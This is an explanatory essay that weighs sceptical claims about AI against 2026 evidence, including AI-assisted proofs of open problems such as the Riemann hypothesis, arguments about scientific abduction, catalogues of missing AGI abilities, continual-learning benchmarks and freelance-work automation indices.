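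Within a year, AI systems had produced solutions new to the literature. METR checked several well-known lists of open problems in August 2026 and found three that people had solved with AI that year. The Anthropic mathematician Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Stephen Smale had put on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled an Erdős problem that is also on the mathematician Ben Green's list, and OpenAI's Astra settled half of another problem on that list. Nobody had constructed these problems for an AI to solve, so by Wyeth's criterion his claim was false by then.

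Companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom mention the ones they fail on, so these successes do not show how often a model succeeds. A success rate can be calculated for Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, a collection of 68 open problems. By September 2026, AI systems had solved two of them within a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution.

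Two out of 68 is a better result than it sounds, because these are problems that people have failed to solve. For comparison, METR counts 13 dated solutions between 2019 and 2025 among the 101 entries on Green's list, which is just under two a year for all the world's mathematicians. The comparison is rough because the lists differ in difficulty and in how many people work on them. Epoch's result refutes the claim that AI systems cannot solve open problems, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that, on a fixed budget, they fail on the great majority of the problems in this set.

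### Fluid equations and an enzyme

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can ever break down, which is one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported cost of $15 million.

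Mynet writes that OpenAI said it had solved the problem, while ENTER.CO writes that the company said it had helped to solve part of it. Neither outlet describes an independent check of the proof. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted their own papers on how certain fluid equations break down under a smooth force. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Buckmaster alleged Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations false.

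In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A Lean proof is excellent evidence that a result is correct, but not that it is new or that anyone needed it. Mathematicians still have to search the literature to find out whether each result is new, as Bloom's correction showed a year earlier.

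If the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, it refutes the claim that AI systems have done nothing important. It is not evidence that they can choose an important problem, because OpenAI chose this one and mathematicians had already worked on it for decades.

The human contribution was harder to separate from the AI's in a biological case. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and, by its own account, had shared its findings with Claude. Demski's readers had discussed a similar case the year before, in which Google's "AI co-scientist" proposed five hypotheses about drug-resistant bacteria and one matched an unpublished finding by the team testing it. A reader later found that the team had published a related result and had apparently given it to the system.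 In both cases the AI system may have added something, but it started with clues from the people who knew most about the answer. At most, the enzyme case refutes the claim that a model cannot contribute to a new finding in biology, but whether a model could originate one remains open.

These cases are difficult partly because a discovery looks much like a mistake until someone checks it. A discovery is by definition absent from the training data, but so are most of the false statements a model could make up. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that discoveries and false statements remain partly mixed even on the frontier of plausible conjectures. A proof checker can separate them in mathematics, but a biologist may need months of experiments.

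However, ease of checking doesn't fully explain where AI succeeds. METR found no clear acceleration in seven optimisation problems, such as training a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, even though anyone with the right hardware can check a new record of that kind.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain points where a function called the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is probably the most famous open question in mathematics. If it is true, it limits how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. The first trillion whole numbers include about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate differs from the exact count by only 38,262.

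On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced in a four-page note that he and Claude had found a proof. He said the method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. He had also generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages but considered it unreadable.

Lean can confirm that code proves the statement written at the top, but not that this statement is the famous hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore reports four separate checks, all finished within a day:

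- The statement is the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts in number theory had vetted beforehand.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

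The communities declared full confidence in the proof. Their certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis and does not mention the generalised version. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

Using one computer program to check another's work is less circular than it may seem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a proof checker follows fixed logical rules and does not guess as a language model does. Different versions of the checker are also unlikely to share the same bug.

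IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* notes that the Clay Institute still lists the problem as unsolved. The institute's rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is a matter of procedure and hardly a reason to doubt the proof.

No comparable check exists for who did what. Alpöge says that he had been preparing for this problem since he was a student and that he steered the work towards the right setting. According to Hindustan Times, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. One technique in that proof does not work for whole numbers, and a long chain of transformations called *theta lifts* replaces it.

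Reports differ on who thought of the chain. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) credits the whole step to Claude. Hindustan Times writes that Alpöge found the substitute and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) also credits Claude with the length. All three rely on Alpöge's note, in which he warns that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense". He also works for the company that makes Claude, which had listed its shares on the stock market the day before. These are good reasons to want the full transcripts before deciding how much of the idea was Claude's, though they don't affect the proof.

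Even on the least generous reading, Claude contributed a great deal to a proof that nobody had found in 167 years. That refutes Patel's remark, as applied to current systems, and Wyeth's claim that language models have proved nothing anyone cares about. It does not refute the claim about human direction, because Alpöge chose the problem and at least part of the approach.

An earlier result is better evidence of independence. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis. According to the company's account, quoted by METR, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. A person still chose the problem, and METR cautions that even when a prompt is simple, expertise may have gone into selecting problems,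 training the model and checking the results.

The model has also not yet given people an explanation they can use. The mathematician Daniel Litt considers the proof very likely correct but says that no human understands it. The same weakness kept Ajeya Cotra from calling her forecast about a publishable mathematics paper fulfilled in August. The mathematician James Maynard points out that proving a theorem is different from explaining why it is true. Someone who defines "discovery" as a new idea that other people can take up and use may reasonably call this one unfinished.

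### Zahavy's argument about the leap to new hypotheses

The strongest remaining sceptical argument concerns how scientists arrive at new theories, an ability close to the "original insight" that the UK AI Security Institute includes in its own catalogue of gaps. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, starts from a diagram that Albert Einstein drew in a letter. A scientist begins with experience, makes an intuitive jump to a set of basic assumptions, and then works out their consequences by logic. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, matches these stages to three kinds of reasoning:

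- *Induction* finds a general rule in many examples. Someone who has seen a thousand dropped cups fall expects the next one to fall too.
- *Deduction* works out what follows from a rule.
- *Abduction* invents a hypothesis that would explain something surprising.

Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but that their structure makes them incapable of the kind of abduction that produced general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

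He argues first that induction could not have produced general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity fitted the data extremely well. Its one known failure was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have produced general relativity either, because Einstein's key principle, that acceleration and gravity are locally indistinguishable, was one of its premises.

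Einstein reached the equivalence principle by imagining what a person would feel while falling from a roof, or inside a box accelerating through space. Zahavy calls this *manipulative abduction*, thinking by acting within an imagined scene, and believes it depends on physical experience that language models lack. To address this, he proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can intervene and see what happens.

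He concedes that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions, and that it could notice that Newton's physics conflicts with the theory of light. He also limits the proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences. The Riemann proof does not refute his argument, because Claude worked from accepted axioms towards a conclusion that Riemann had already stated.

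New kinds of proof raise a problem for the three categories of reasoning, because a mathematician who finds one has done more than follow rules, even if every line is a deduction. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that none of the three alone explains where new mathematical content comes from. If a defender of Zahavy counts every proof as deduction, no mathematical achievement can be evidence against Zahavy's claim.

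Zahavy's claim about physical experience is the weakest part of his argument. Einstein's example shows at most how one physicist reached one theory. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) cites a reply to Zahavy that Einstein's route to general relativity was not the only possible one, and concludes that having a body may be enough for such a leap but is not always necessary. The scene of a man falling from a roof can also be described in a few sentences, which a language model can read and reason about. Zahavy accepts that the ARC-AGI grid puzzles already require ordinary abduction, because they give too few examples for statistics. The best models now solve nearly all of those puzzles, so the rest of his claim depends on whether theories in physics require more than ordinary abduction.

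### Can a model give up the obvious answer?

In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tried to make part of the argument measurable. They split a scientific leap into four steps and tested the second, in which a thinker abandons the natural answer because the facts rule it out.

In one of their simplest problems, a model sees one item go into a hidden set and one item come out, and has to describe the set. The natural answer is that the set contains a single item. The researchers then add conditions. The set has at most three items, and an operation rearranges them. The operation leaves the incoming item in place but must move something, and doing it twice restores the original order. The only possible answer is now a set of three, in which the incoming item stays in place and the other two swap.

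Shi and colleagues gave 14 models 259 problems of this general type. In about 13,300 answers to problems with such conditions, the models gave the natural answer only once. Three of the models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions, and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. These models can abandon the natural answer when it does not fit the problem.

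But the researchers acknowledge that they supplied the conditions and the form of the answer. Einstein had to decide which facts mattered and what kind of theory to look for. The test is closer to solving a well-posed puzzle than to inventing general relativity, so it refutes only the claim that models cannot reject an obvious answer.

Famous discoveries make poor test questions because models have read about them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a model with 20 billion parameters which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the facts in new terms. One example compared Einstein's relativity with an older theory by Hendrik Lorentz. The model chose correctly in 87% of trials when it saw the real names and in 48% when the researchers disguised them. Guessing would give 50%. It still recognised relativity every time, probably because it recognised the formula. The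 study used a small model and only 60 trials per condition, but it shows how recall can be mistaken for scientific judgement.

### Training a model on the past

A more direct test is to train a model only on texts from before a discovery and see whether it can make that discovery. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers first submit the design of their system and its training method. A committee would then choose a breakthrough, which the developers would not know in advance, and the system would learn from everything known up to that point and nothing later.

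Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has popularised a version of the test with a cut-off just before 1905, when Einstein published special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time. The website Mentat quotes him as saying that current systems "clearly can't" pass it.

The closest thing to a result comes from Michael Hla, an independent researcher. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, he trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. Mentat reports that when Hla gave the model experimental results from the period, it occasionally produced the right idea, such as that light must consist of separate pieces. It also explained particles "in terms of steam engines and rivers".

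Neither side can conclude much from this. Hla's model is far smaller than the leading ones, which train on trillions of tokens, so its confused answers don't show what a stronger model would do with the same evidence. Its occasional good answers are also weak evidence unless we know how many bad ones it gave. Hassabis's judgement is a prediction about leading systems, and nobody appears to have run the test on one. Far less text survives from before 1905 than today's developers use, so it may be impossible to build a model of that strength without later material.

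Later material can also get into the training data by accident. A scanned Victorian book may have a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. Researchers have since trained a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, on English texts from before 1931. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* lists such leaks among the difficulties. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several historical models with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models generally seemed to lack information about events after their cut-off dates, but according to the paper, this does not rule out a leak.

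General relativity is a better test of Zahavy's claim than special relativity, because almost no data made it necessary. By 1905 other physicists had already written down much of the mathematics of special relativity, and what remained was largely to reinterpret it. If testers gave the model only the experiments that later proved important, they would also give away part of the answer, because selecting those experiments is part of the scientist's job.

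A fair version of the test would use perhaps 20 historical puzzles, some of which needed a new theory and some of which did not. Mercury's orbit needed one, but an unseen planet, Neptune, explained why Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century. Using both kinds of puzzle would expose a model that always proposes a new theory or always patches the old one. The model would submit one hypothesis per puzzle, with a prediction that distinguishes that hypothesis from its rivals, and judges would score the answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Repeated success on the puzzles that needed a new theory, without leaks, would refute Zahavy's claim for that model. Failure would support the claim only if the model could solve ordinary physics problems of the period.

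Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has also suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that it does not know about yet. Researchers could use today's strongest models without having to recreate the knowledge of an earlier period. They would pick findings that laboratories have confirmed but not published, give the model only what was public beforehand, and compare its hypotheses with those of scientists in the same field. The enzyme and co-scientist disputes show that the most important precaution is to keep anyone who knows the answer from writing the prompt.

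## Catalogues of missing abilities, and the case of learning on the job

Several published lists of what AI systems still lack include original insight. These lists are meant to cover all the important gaps, in order to track progress towards AGI.

### The AI Security Institute's indicators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, asked what still prevents AI systems from automating most cognitive labour. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, gives the institute's answer as of September 2025, based on published research, interviews with experts inside and outside the institute, and an internal workshop. According to AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), most interviewees believed larger language models would be enough to reach AGI. Experts who think AI needs a different design might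 have listed different limitations.

The report identifies eight limitations, which the summary groups under six headings. For each, AISI suggests evidence that would indicate progress.

| Limitation | Suggested evidence of progress | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to check | A win in a judged competition, such as an essay prize | Doubtful; Ajeya Cotra still called AI agents' writing poor in August |
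| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer tasks completed in METR's tests | Clear progress in software work |
| Complex environments | Better results in field tests, such as running a vending machine | Open; agents still fail many tasks even in simulated workplaces |
| Reliability | Fewer errors in long reasoning and fewer invented facts | Some progress; even the best model still gets some of the simple questions in Humanity's First Exam wrong |
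| Adaptability | Better use of context, and models that adapt their own weights outside the laboratory | Partly met |
| Original insight | More AI hypotheses that hold up, and AI-written papers in leading journals | The Riemann proof is stronger evidence than AISI asked for, but it is not a paper and a mathematician directed the work |

The essay prize and the journal paper are events that either happen or don't, but the other indicators have no threshold, so deciding whether a system has met them takes judgement.

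Progress on long tasks is the easiest to measure. AISI assumed that the length of software task a model can complete half the time would keep doubling every seven months, and expected it to reach a month by 2030. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) cites METR data in which this length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, or about eight doublings in three years, one every four and a half months. Even if it doubled only every seven months from 16 hours onward, it would reach a month (about 167 working hours) in 2028.

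AISI also thought people still had the advantage on tasks longer than a few hours. Mineault and colleagues estimate from METR's data that human testers finished only about 20% of 16-hour tasks, so people may have lost that advantage in software work. But models are much less dependable than the 16-hour figure suggests. The ratio Mineault and colleagues report implies that Mythos would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about three hours.

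### Lists based on human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence and weighted equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which includes linking new pieces of information, remembering stories and events, and recalling something exactly after a delay. One item tests whether a system keeps applying a user's corrections without a reminder.

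Because all ten abilities count equally, a system that cannot store memories at all loses only ten points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent, whatever its total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the results using, among other methods, a geometric mean, which is close to zero if any part is near zero. On working memory, GPT-5's ordinary average is 43.8 out of 100 and its geometric mean is 1.9.

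Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten separate scores.

Google DeepMind's list, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also has ten entries. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same private tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting what share of the adults each system outperforms. They illustrate this with profiles of imaginary systems and do not yet report results for real ones.

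The two lists treat memory aids in opposite ways. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and document search as workarounds that hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and because people use the whole system. They admit this is a little like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Under their rule, a model that kept good notes could score well above zero on memory. GPT-5's score of zero is therefore a claim about how the model stores information, and it does not show what a system built around the model can remember.

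### A list drawn from jobs

Steve Newman began with work that people actually do. In *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is It That People Do?*, on the blog Second Thoughts, which appears to date from early 2025, he describes four tasks that he expected AI systems to struggle with:

- turning $100,000 into $1 million by building a business
- planning a child's summer activities around camps, friends and relatives
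- writing an insightful blog post
- working as a support specialist at a software company

He uses these to derive a set of missing capabilities, including judgement, metacognition, and learning and memory. He based the list on a discussion with people from AI companies, universities and investment firms, and reports no tests.

| List | Typical entry | What a tester would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
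| AISI | Adaptability | How much progress is enough |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Recalling a short text exactly after a delay | The length of the delay, and which aids to allow |
| Burnell and colleagues | Metacognition | The tasks themselves |
| Newman | Support specialist at a software company | The period, the pass mark and the human comparison |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, divides its AI Capability Indicators into nine domains, such as "Knowledge, learning and memory", which are about as broad as DeepMind's faculties. Newman's jobs are closer to specified gaps because an employer already has some idea of what doing the job well means. But an agent's failure at a job doesn't show which ability it lacked.

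### Why "metacognition" is not yet a specified gap

Burnell and colleagues define metacognition as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. A system could be good at one part of this and bad at another. For example, it might accurately estimate how likely its answers are to be right but keep using a method that has failed five times.

One precisely stated gap in metacognition would be that, on 1,000 new questions, a named model is right less than 80% of the time when it assigns 90% confidence to its answer. Another would be that, after three failures with one method, the model switches to another in fewer than half of cases. A model could close the first gap without closing the second.

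An example from Mineault and colleagues shows how hard it is to diagnose a missing faculty from a failure. They asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to build a small web app with three chess puzzles, each solvable by checkmate in one move. None of the models succeeded reliably. Usually the app worked but a position was illegal. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did not change its approach after repeated feedback, although it could have checked the positions with chess software that the app already used. The researchers call this a failure of metacognition, but it could also come from a poor grasp of chess positions, and a direct instruction to use the chess software might have fixed it.

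Successes are just as hard to interpret. Newman's post opens with a remark by the researcher Jack Morris that AI may solve the Riemann hypothesis before it can reliably plan him a weekend trip. A mathematician objected in the comments that anyone who proved a conjecture of that kind would show metacognition, judgement, learning and creativity. Claude has since done much of the work on such a proof. Either Claude has those faculties or a proof is possible without them, and we can't tell which from the lists.

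### How much benchmarks leave out

Mineault and colleagues argue that AI progresses fastest where there is plenty of training data and a good test. They use the phrase "cognitive dark matter" for mental functions that shape behaviour but leave few traces in it, such as metacognition, lifelong learning and emotional intelligence.

To see whether developers measure these functions, the researchers collected the 37 benchmarks in the launch reports for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had GPT-5.2 assign mental functions to each benchmark, and repeated this 50 times to check that the results were stable. They used an existing scheme that sorts functions into three tiers: those AI has largely mastered, those where it has made partial progress, and those researchers have rarely explored. Almost all the benchmarks reached only the middle tier. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2,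 which requires switching to new rules, and τ²-bench, which tests cooperation with customers.

This is useful evidence about what three developers chose to publish in late 2025, but weaker evidence about AI research as a whole, because a launch report includes only a selection of tests. The argument is also partly circular, since few benchmarks would be expected for functions that the scheme calls "rarely explored". However, Burnell and colleagues separately report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

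### How a deployed model keeps information

Nearly every list includes the ability to keep learning. The participants in Newman's discussion broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers. Some of AISI's interviewees thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

During training, a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, change many times. After release the developer normally freezes them, so a conversation leaves the model itself unchanged. A deployed system can still keep information in several ways:

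- The *context* is everything the model receives with a request, such as the conversation so far and any attached documents. It has a maximum length, and a new conversation starts without it.
- *Notes* are text that the harness saves and puts into later requests. They may record a user's preferences, a lesson from a mistake or the steps of a procedure.
- *Retrieval* is a search through stored documents for passages that seem relevant to the request. If the search misses a passage, the model answers without it.
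- *Retraining* produces a new version of the model, but a developer does this only occasionally and seldom for the sake of one customer's office.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts these methods into one formula. At stage *n*, a system has weights θₙ and stored material sₙ, such as its notes. An update rule U uses new experience eₙ to change one or both:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

In most current agents, θ stays fixed and only *s* changes. Such an agent is like an employee who can improve at the work only by writing a better handbook and rereading it every morning.

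If experience changed the weights, the system would not have to find and reread what it had learned. It might also acquire skills that are hard to put into words, as a typist does. The main technical danger is *catastrophic forgetting*, which researchers described in 1989, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. Training a small set of extra weights while leaving the main ones unchanged can reduce this, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest such a module as a possible long-term memory. Changing weights also complicate evaluation, because test results from January might no longer describe the system in March. Notes are easier to manage, since a person can read them and delete a wrong one.

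Some companies already sell a form of weight updating. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, lets customers connect a freely available model to their workplace software, collect feedback on its work and retrain it automatically. Its customers include Harvey, whose system learns the details of contract analysis. This partly meets AISI's indicator, which requires such methods to move beyond laboratory demonstrations. But the description comes from the company, which gives no figures for how much the models improve, and people still supervise the process.

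### Patel's claim, Hassabis's claim and the reply

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of the claim in an essay in June 2025. He argued that language models do not get better at a job as a person would, even when they start out better than the average person. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of children who have never played. Each child tries once and leaves, and the teacher uses what went wrong to write instructions for the next child. No child would learn to play well this way, however good the instructions became.

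In interviews, Demis Hassabis has listed continual learning, long-term planning and consistency among the abilities that current systems lack, and he expects AGI to need continual learning. A workplace trial could refute Patel's claim, but Hassabis's is harder to test because it also depends on what one means by AGI.

The usual reply is that a system can learn a job without changing its weights if its context is long enough and its notes are good enough. AISI accepts this as one possible route, alongside faster ways of adapting the weights. People also rely on manuals, old emails and handover notes, and an agent can read these much faster than a new employee. The saxophone comparison may also exaggerate the difficulty, since playing an instrument is a physical skill and much office work is already done in text.

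Someone who read or listened at 200 words a minute for eight hours would take in 96,000 words, or roughly 130,000 tokens, so a context of one million tokens would hold fewer than eight such days. No employee takes in words without a break, but an agent's own reasoning and tool results also use up space. Over a month or more, the system therefore has to choose what to keep, and a test could check whether it chooses well. Hendrycks and colleagues expect long contexts to fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated information.

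### A trial against new employees

Newman's support specialist is a good basis for a testable claim. A software company could give 20 newly hired specialists and 20 separate copies of an agent the same manuals, a similar mix of customer questions and the same kind of feedback for four weeks. Each copy could keep what it learned in any form. Every Friday, both groups would answer a new set of questions of matched difficulty, and the company would record the share they resolved correctly and how much of their colleagues' time they used.

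The trial would need three further checks:

- A new copy of the agent with no experience would answer the same Friday questions. If it did as well as the experienced copies, they would have learned nothing useful.
- The company would change part of its product in the third week, to see who stopped giving outdated answers.
- Some questions of the first week's type would return in the last week, to reveal forgetting.

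The specified gap would then be that, as of December 2026, the median new employee closes a larger share of the distance between their starting score and a perfect score in four weeks than any commercially available agent does. The share matters because an agent may start much higher and have less room to improve. The company should also publish the scores, because few employers would mind if an agent that resolved 95% of questions on its first day never improved, even though it would fit Patel's description.

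### What the existing tests found

No published test matches this design, though several include parts of it. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) put agents into 50 simulated workplace scenarios, each with two to six tasks. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 35% of them in results from January. That figure measures how well agents cope with an unfamiliar workplace, but by itself it is little evidence of whether they improve there.

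*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists earlier tests of learning across tasks, including LifelongAgentBench and SWE-Bench-CL from 2025. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests are built around general skills, like writing database queries, which a strong model may already have from training. An agent can then score well without learning anything from the tasks.

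Asawa and colleagues therefore hid facts in each task that no model could know beforehand. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database whose tables have obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for some other products. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more by making fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables change and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

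They ran each system both with its earlier experience and without it, and calculated the *normalised gain*:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 60 out of 100 without experience and 70 with it, its gain is 10/40, or 25%. The best gain across all six fields was 25.4%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the entire history in its context. With a notepad instead, the same model gained 18.2%. ACE, a system designed to build up a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run.

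These gains refute the literal claim that a model with fixed weights cannot get better at a job through experience. They also support part of the reply to Patel, since a plain long context did better than most of the special memory systems. Similarly, Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness kept its reasoning than when it had only its notes. But these tasks are much shorter than a month of work, whose full history would not fit in the context.

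The agents also learned unreliably. They often held on to an early mistake despite feedback that their answers were wrong, or gave too much weight to the most recent examples. A new employee may do this too, but Asawa and colleagues report no human scores for comparison. Experts who reviewed the tasks confirmed that experience should help, though nobody knows how much of the possible gain a person would achieve.

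*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to real employment. It has 120 tasks across 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next, where it can use what it learned earlier. The best performer, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks, even though it could revise a failed submission once after feedback.

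These percentages alone don't show how much Opus 5 learned. Suppose a system learned nothing and had the same 74.7% chance of passing every level it reached. It would complete all five levels in 0.747⁵, or about 23.3%, of tasks and pass about 45% of levels overall. The real figures are very close to these. Opus 5 may still have learned something, since later levels may be harder and experience may have made up for the difference. To find out, researchers would also need to test a fresh copy on the later levels. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, using five series of 100 tasks that agents attempt both in order and separately.

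*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) provides the missing human learning curve, though for unfamiliar games instead of jobs. After a round with a lower score, the top three human players, all students, set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The best student also outscored every AI system. But agents did better in games that required long sequences of actions or exact calculation, and some students stopped experimenting in later rounds. Comparing agents with the most successful students also overstates how well a typical newcomer would do.

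Agents may be improving quickly. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave agents 134 realistic tasks, with at least 12 hours for each, and reports that the speed at which they learn doubles roughly every three months. It measured learning within a single long task, which may not carry over to the next. If the trend applies more widely, results for the models that Asawa and colleagues tested in the first half of 2026 understate what agents could do by December.

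So no one has yet tested whether an agent can learn a job over a month as well as a new employee. Companies that already retrain models on workplace feedback could run the trial with two groups of agents, one that only keeps notes and one whose weights also change. If the second group did no better, Patel and Hassabis would have less reason to treat fixed weights as the obstacle.

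## Paid work and everyday errands

A month-long trial comparing an agent with new employees would show whether it can learn a job. People more often claim that AI cannot do a job at all, which is harder to test because a job involves many duties. A bookkeeper enters invoices, but she also notices when one is missing, asks the supplier about it and is responsible for the accounts at the end of the year. An agent that enters every invoice correctly might still be unable to replace her.

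A tester has to decide how much of the job to include in the test. At one extreme, the prompt contains the request and every relevant document, and the agent only has to produce the result. At the other, the agent receives a short request and must work out which documents matter, which are out of date, and whether the request makes sense.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, is near the first extreme. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) classifies it among the tests that do not put the agent in a realistic workspace containing files it doesn't need. A good GDPval score shows that experts often like the model's work at least as much as a professional's, but not that the model could have found the right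 material itself.

Developers still report GDPval scores when they launch models. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call the benchmark inadequate for today's models because it was made before agents were in common use, though they are promoting a rival.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The work includes architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9. The agent receives the client's brief and files; for one advertisement, the only file was a voice recording. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept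 the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, and Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on 10 November. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%.

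Better elicitation probably accounts for part of the rise. For the July results, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. The low scores of 2025 may therefore have understated what that year's models could do.

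The November result refutes the claim that AI agents cannot complete freelance projects to a professional standard. Still, no model on the November list did so for as many as half of these 240 projects within the time and budget allowed. Projects with many files that must be consistent with one another, such as a 3D model of a house, remain especially difficult. The index leaves out conversations with the client and projects that last for months, so 41.3% is not the share of all remote work that AI can do.

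### When the agent has to find the context

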